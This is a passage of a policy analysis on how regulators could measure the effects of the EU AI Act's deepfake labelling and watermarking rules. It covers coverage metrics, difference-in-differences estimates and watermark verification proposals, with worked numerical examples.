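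Regulators should publish figures for both trust in genuine unlabelled material and belief in unlabelled fakes. Labelling some content can lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic (the implied authenticity effect), so a rise in trust in genuine material is an improvement only if belief in fakes doesn't rise too.

Impersonation fraud is the closest of the eight measures to actual harm, but changes in it are the hardest to attribute to a labelling law. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to avoid marks, banks may tighten their checks in the same year, and a victim may never learn whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. Police reports can also rise because a new law makes people more alert, so the formula uses an annual survey of a random sample, with the same questions each year.

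### A sample of 1,000 posts

Suppose a regulator draws 1,000 posts at random from a platform and establishes which are AI-made.

| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Genuine | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 30%, since 60 of the 200 AI-made posts are labelled. Label accuracy is about 88%, since 60 of the 68 labels are correct. Of the 932 unlabelled posts, 140 are AI-made, or 15%, down from 20% before the platform used labels. A viewer who assumes that an unlabelled post is genuine is still wrong about one time in seven.

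A regulator that counted only labels would record 68. Suppose that a year later the share of AI-made posts has doubled, to 400 in every 1,000, and that the platform labels 100 of them and again mislabels 8 genuine posts. The count has risen by 59%, to 108, and label accuracy has improved to 93%. But coverage has fallen to 25%, and 34% of unlabelled posts are now AI-made. The platform could truthfully report more labels and more accurate labelling, even though its users had become much more likely to see unlabelled AI-made posts.

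Regulators should publish label coverage by views as well as by posts, because some posts reach far more people than others. If the 60 labelled AI posts in the first sample had 1,000 views each and the 140 unlabelled ones had 3,000 each, labels would cover 30% of the posts but only 12.5% of the views (60,000 of 480,000).

### Estimating a law's effect

Four methods can help to separate a law's effect on these indicators from everything else that changes at the same time.

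Repeated test posts are the simplest measure. Testers upload the same mix of AI-made and genuine files to the same platforms every month and record which ones the platforms label. Because the mix stays constant, a change in the result reflects a change in the platforms' behaviour, not in what users post. Some of the files should be new each time, since a platform could learn to recognise the old ones.

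Random samples of feeds show what people encounter. Rijsbosch and colleagues used keyword searches, which suit a study of risky topics but don't represent an ordinary user's feed. A regulator could instead recruit volunteers to share what appears in their feeds, or require large platforms to supply a random sample of viewed posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues also warn that platforms are hard to compare because their rules, users and label types differ.

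Surveys with embedded experiments can separate the effect of labels from what people learn for themselves. Each year, half of a random sample sees a set of posts, including fakes, with labels, and the other half sees the same posts without them. Suppose average belief in the fakes is 50 points without labels and 41 with them in the first year, then 44 without and 38 with them two years later. Both groups have become more sceptical, but the effect of the labels has shrunk from 9 points to 6. Without the unlabelled group, regulators would see only the fall from 41 to 38 and would credit all of it to the labels.

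Staggered dates allow a comparison between companies that a rule already binds and companies that it doesn't bind yet. Economists call the calculation a difference in differences:

effect = (change among newly bound companies) − (change among the comparison companies).

Suppose that older generators mark 60% of their output in November and 85% in January, after their deadline, while newer generators, which were already bound by the rule, go from 90% to 93%. The estimated effect of the deadline is 25 − 3 = 22 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if the older generators would also have improved by 3 points without the deadline, which is doubtful because the newer ones had little room left to improve.

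### What the EU's two dates allow

The EU's dates allow this comparison for marking, but for very little else. The December deadline delayed only the marking duty for older generators, so all deployers had the same deadline for labelling deepfakes. Viewers also saw marked and unmarked content in the same feeds. Nobody can therefore use the four-month gap to estimate the law's effect on belief or fraud.

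Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all began watermarking text before the deadline, so even for marking, a comparison of November with January would miss these earlier changes and underestimate the law's effect. The comparison would work best for companies that made their changes at the last moment.

It also needs data from before 2 December. A regulator who didn't test the older generators by then can't do so later, though unedited original files that users made earlier could fill part of the gap.

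Some baseline data do exist:

- **Marking:** the test of 50 image generators carried out before the duty applied.
- **Coverage:** Indicator's upload tests of October 2025 and March 2026. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) also examined AI imagery and its labels on TikTok and Instagram a year before the law took effect.
- **Belief:** the German Instagram experiment of April 2025, which researchers could repeat with the same design and an older, more representative sample.

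There seems to be no comparable baseline for label accuracy, for how often people notice labels in real feeds, or for AI impersonation fraud across the EU. The coverage figures also come from different generators, files and platforms, so the difference between an early result and a later one would not measure the law's effect. Regulators would learn more from repeating one of the early tests exactly than from designing a better one.

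### Proposals for checking watermarks

Outsiders can run upload tests without a company's permission, but they can't check a text watermark without its key. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the main failure in the dispute over Claude's watermark was that nobody outside Anthropic could verify either the company's assurances or its critics' claims. They set out five requirements:

1. **Matched outputs and scores.** Companies release answers to the same prompts with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score and the threshold for a positive result.
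2. **Configuration.** Companies disclose how strongly they apply the watermark, whether they switch it off for very predictable text, and how much of each type of output this affects.
3. **Audits.** An accredited body checks how the company manages its keys, including whether it gives different customers different ones. People whose writing a detector flags can contest the result without relying on the company alone.
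4. **A shared test protocol.** Everyone measures quality and detection in the same way, with separate results for each language and type of content.
5. **A common interface.** A user can submit a text once and get a scored answer, with error rates, from every company's detector.

A company could meet the first two by itself. Nemecek and colleagues point out that producing matched outputs only requires changing a setting, and that publishing the configuration would not reveal the key. OpenAI has since let API customers switch the watermark on and off for some of its models, so they can produce matched outputs and compare them. Its detector still doesn't give a score.

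Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate that states where a watermark works and where it fails. Before release, the company would commit to specific versions of its model and detector and name the languages, text lengths and kinds of editing it covers. Tests on fresh data would then measure the error rates for each combination, and the certificate would include bad results. It would not be an official EU certificate of compliance.

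Each time somebody checks a text, the detector would issue a signed report with one of three results: watermark supported, not supported, or inconclusive. It would reach the result by comparing the text's score with those of texts whose origin is known:

*p*₀ = (1 + unmarked texts scoring at least as high) ÷ (1 + all unmarked texts)

*p*₁ = (1 + marked texts scoring no higher) ÷ (1 + all marked texts)

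The detector rules out "unmarked" if *p*₀ is at most 1%, and "marked" if *p*₁ is at most 10%. The limit for "unmarked" is stricter because Delbianco and colleagues consider a false accusation worse than a missed watermark.

Suppose the detector has 499 unmarked and 499 marked reference texts and checks a disputed letter. If two unmarked texts score at least as high as the letter, *p*₀ is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, and the detector rules out "unmarked". If 149 marked texts score no higher than the letter, *p*₁ is 150 ÷ 500, or 30%, so "marked" remains possible and the result is "watermark supported". If 24 unmarked texts had scored at least as high as the letter, *p*₀ would be 5%, both explanations would remain possible, and the result would be "inconclusive". The detector also returns "inconclusive" if it rules out both explanations, which may mean the company has changed its model since the tests.

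This method makes it harder to present weak evidence as a verdict, but it could be gamed. A detector that always answered "inconclusive" would never accuse anyone falsely, so the certificate must also state how often the detector reaches no verdict. That rate depends on the kind of text as well as its length. In the simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, the detector reached no verdict on 5% of 1,600-token documents with varied wording and on 52% of more predictable ones, although both were edited equally.

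While the Code was still in draft, WITNESS (2026) made a simpler proposal, that signatories publish summaries of their testing and monitoring results in return for the legal advantages of signing.

### What the Code and the AI Act already require

The final Code of Practice includes parts of these proposals but leaves out most of what would let outsiders check a company's claims.

| Proposal | What the Code requires of signatories |
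|---|---|
| Matched outputs and a scored detector | Nothing |
| Published configuration | Nothing public; authorities can request documentation and access |
| Independent audit | Optional use of outside experts |
| Shared test protocol | Internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist |
| Error rates for different kinds of text | Yes, by length, subject and variety, but languages are not listed |
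| Common interface | Compatible watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 |
| Signed detector report | Yes, with a code identifying the content, the detector used and the time, but no score or error rate |
| "Inconclusive" result | Nothing |
| Public summaries of test results | Nothing |

The Code sets a deadline for compatible detectors and requires tests on varied content, so Nemecek and colleagues are too harsh when they write that it specifies none of the missing safeguards. They are right that it doesn't require independent checking.

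The AI Office has stronger powers than the Code suggests. The Council of the EU's text of the amending law lets it appoint independent auditors, order companies to explain their systems and require them to keep relevant data. These powers cover Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as AI systems built into very large platforms. The AI Office could therefore commission an audit of a watermark without waiting for a new accreditation body, though a company might object that data protection law governs how it assigns keys to customers.

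The Commission could also impose a shared protocol by adopting common rules on marking and labelling, but the amended Article 50, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, allows this only if it considers the Code inadequate. In July it concluded that the Code was adequate. The Commission and the AI Board must also regularly monitor whether codes of practice achieve their objectives. But this Code's specific objectives are to help companies comply and to help authorities assess compliance, so the Commission could report success without examining viewers' beliefs.

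The Act's formal reviews have a similar weakness. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives the official timetable:

- **By 2 August 2028:** a report on whether to change the list of systems that need transparency measures and how to improve supervision.
- **By 2 August 2029:** a public evaluation of the whole Act.
- **By 2 August 2031:** an assessment of enforcement.

The 2028 report must pay specific attention to the authorities' resources, the fines they have imposed, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. It doesn't have to cover how many deepfakes carried labels or whether people believed the labelled ones less. The AI Office must also develop a methodology to guide the reviews, but only for evaluating risk levels and deciding which systems to add to the Act's lists.

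Article 112 does not prevent the Commission from reporting outcomes anyway. National authorities must give the Commission information on request, and it must consider findings from other relevant sources. If quarterly test uploads and feed samples began in January 2027, the Commission would have six rounds of results by mid-2028. If it waits until it starts writing the report, it will have only one round, which is not enough to show a trend.

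### Cost, privacy and the unknown share of AI content

Measuring all this would cost less than it may seem. In the 1,000-post example, the margin of error on coverage is about 6 percentage points either way. A regulator would need about 7,000 posts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. If two inspectors each spent two minutes on every post, the work would take about 470 hours, or three months for one person. Large surveys cost more, but a regulator could run them once a year. When the AI Office finds that a company it supervises has broken the rules, it can also recover the full cost of that supervision.

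Privacy is a more serious objection, because a record of somebody's feed can reveal their politics, health or sexuality. Regulators can reduce the risk by using only public posts and volunteers' feeds, and by keeping the totals and deleting the individual records. Detectors create a similar risk when people upload private files to them. The Code requires companies to delete those files and encourages detectors that need only a derived version from which nobody can read the original. These safeguards leave out private messages, which fraudsters use, so regulators would have to survey victims to fill that gap.

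The hardest objection to measuring coverage is that it depends on the number of AI-made posts, which nobody knows. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort deliberately difficult pictures into real and AI-generated. They were right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

A regulator can correct for inspectors' mistakes after measuring how often they make them. Adding posts of known origin to the sample reveals two rates: *d*, the share of AI-made posts that inspectors detect, and *f*, the share of genuine posts that they wrongly flag. The true share of AI-made posts is then

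(share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*).

If inspectors detect 70% of AI-made posts and wrongly flag 5% of genuine ones, they will flag 180 of the 1,000 posts in the example. The correction gives (0.18 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.20, the true share. But it becomes unreliable when inspectors do little better than guess. If they were right 54% of the time about both kinds of post, a one-percentage-point error in the share flagged would move the estimate by 12.5 points.

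Watermark detectors offer a second source of evidence. Suppose inspectors find 120 AI-made posts, the companies' detectors find 100, and 60 appear on both lists. The capture-recapture method, which ecologists use to count fish, would estimate the total number of AI-made posts as 120 × 100 ÷ 60 = 200. This assumes that inspectors and detectors find posts independently and make no false identifications. If the posts that inspectors spot most easily are also the most likely to keep their watermarks, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

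Regulators should publish label coverage in real feeds as a range and rely more on test uploads to judge whether platforms are improving. Testers make or choose the uploaded files, so they know which ones should carry a label.
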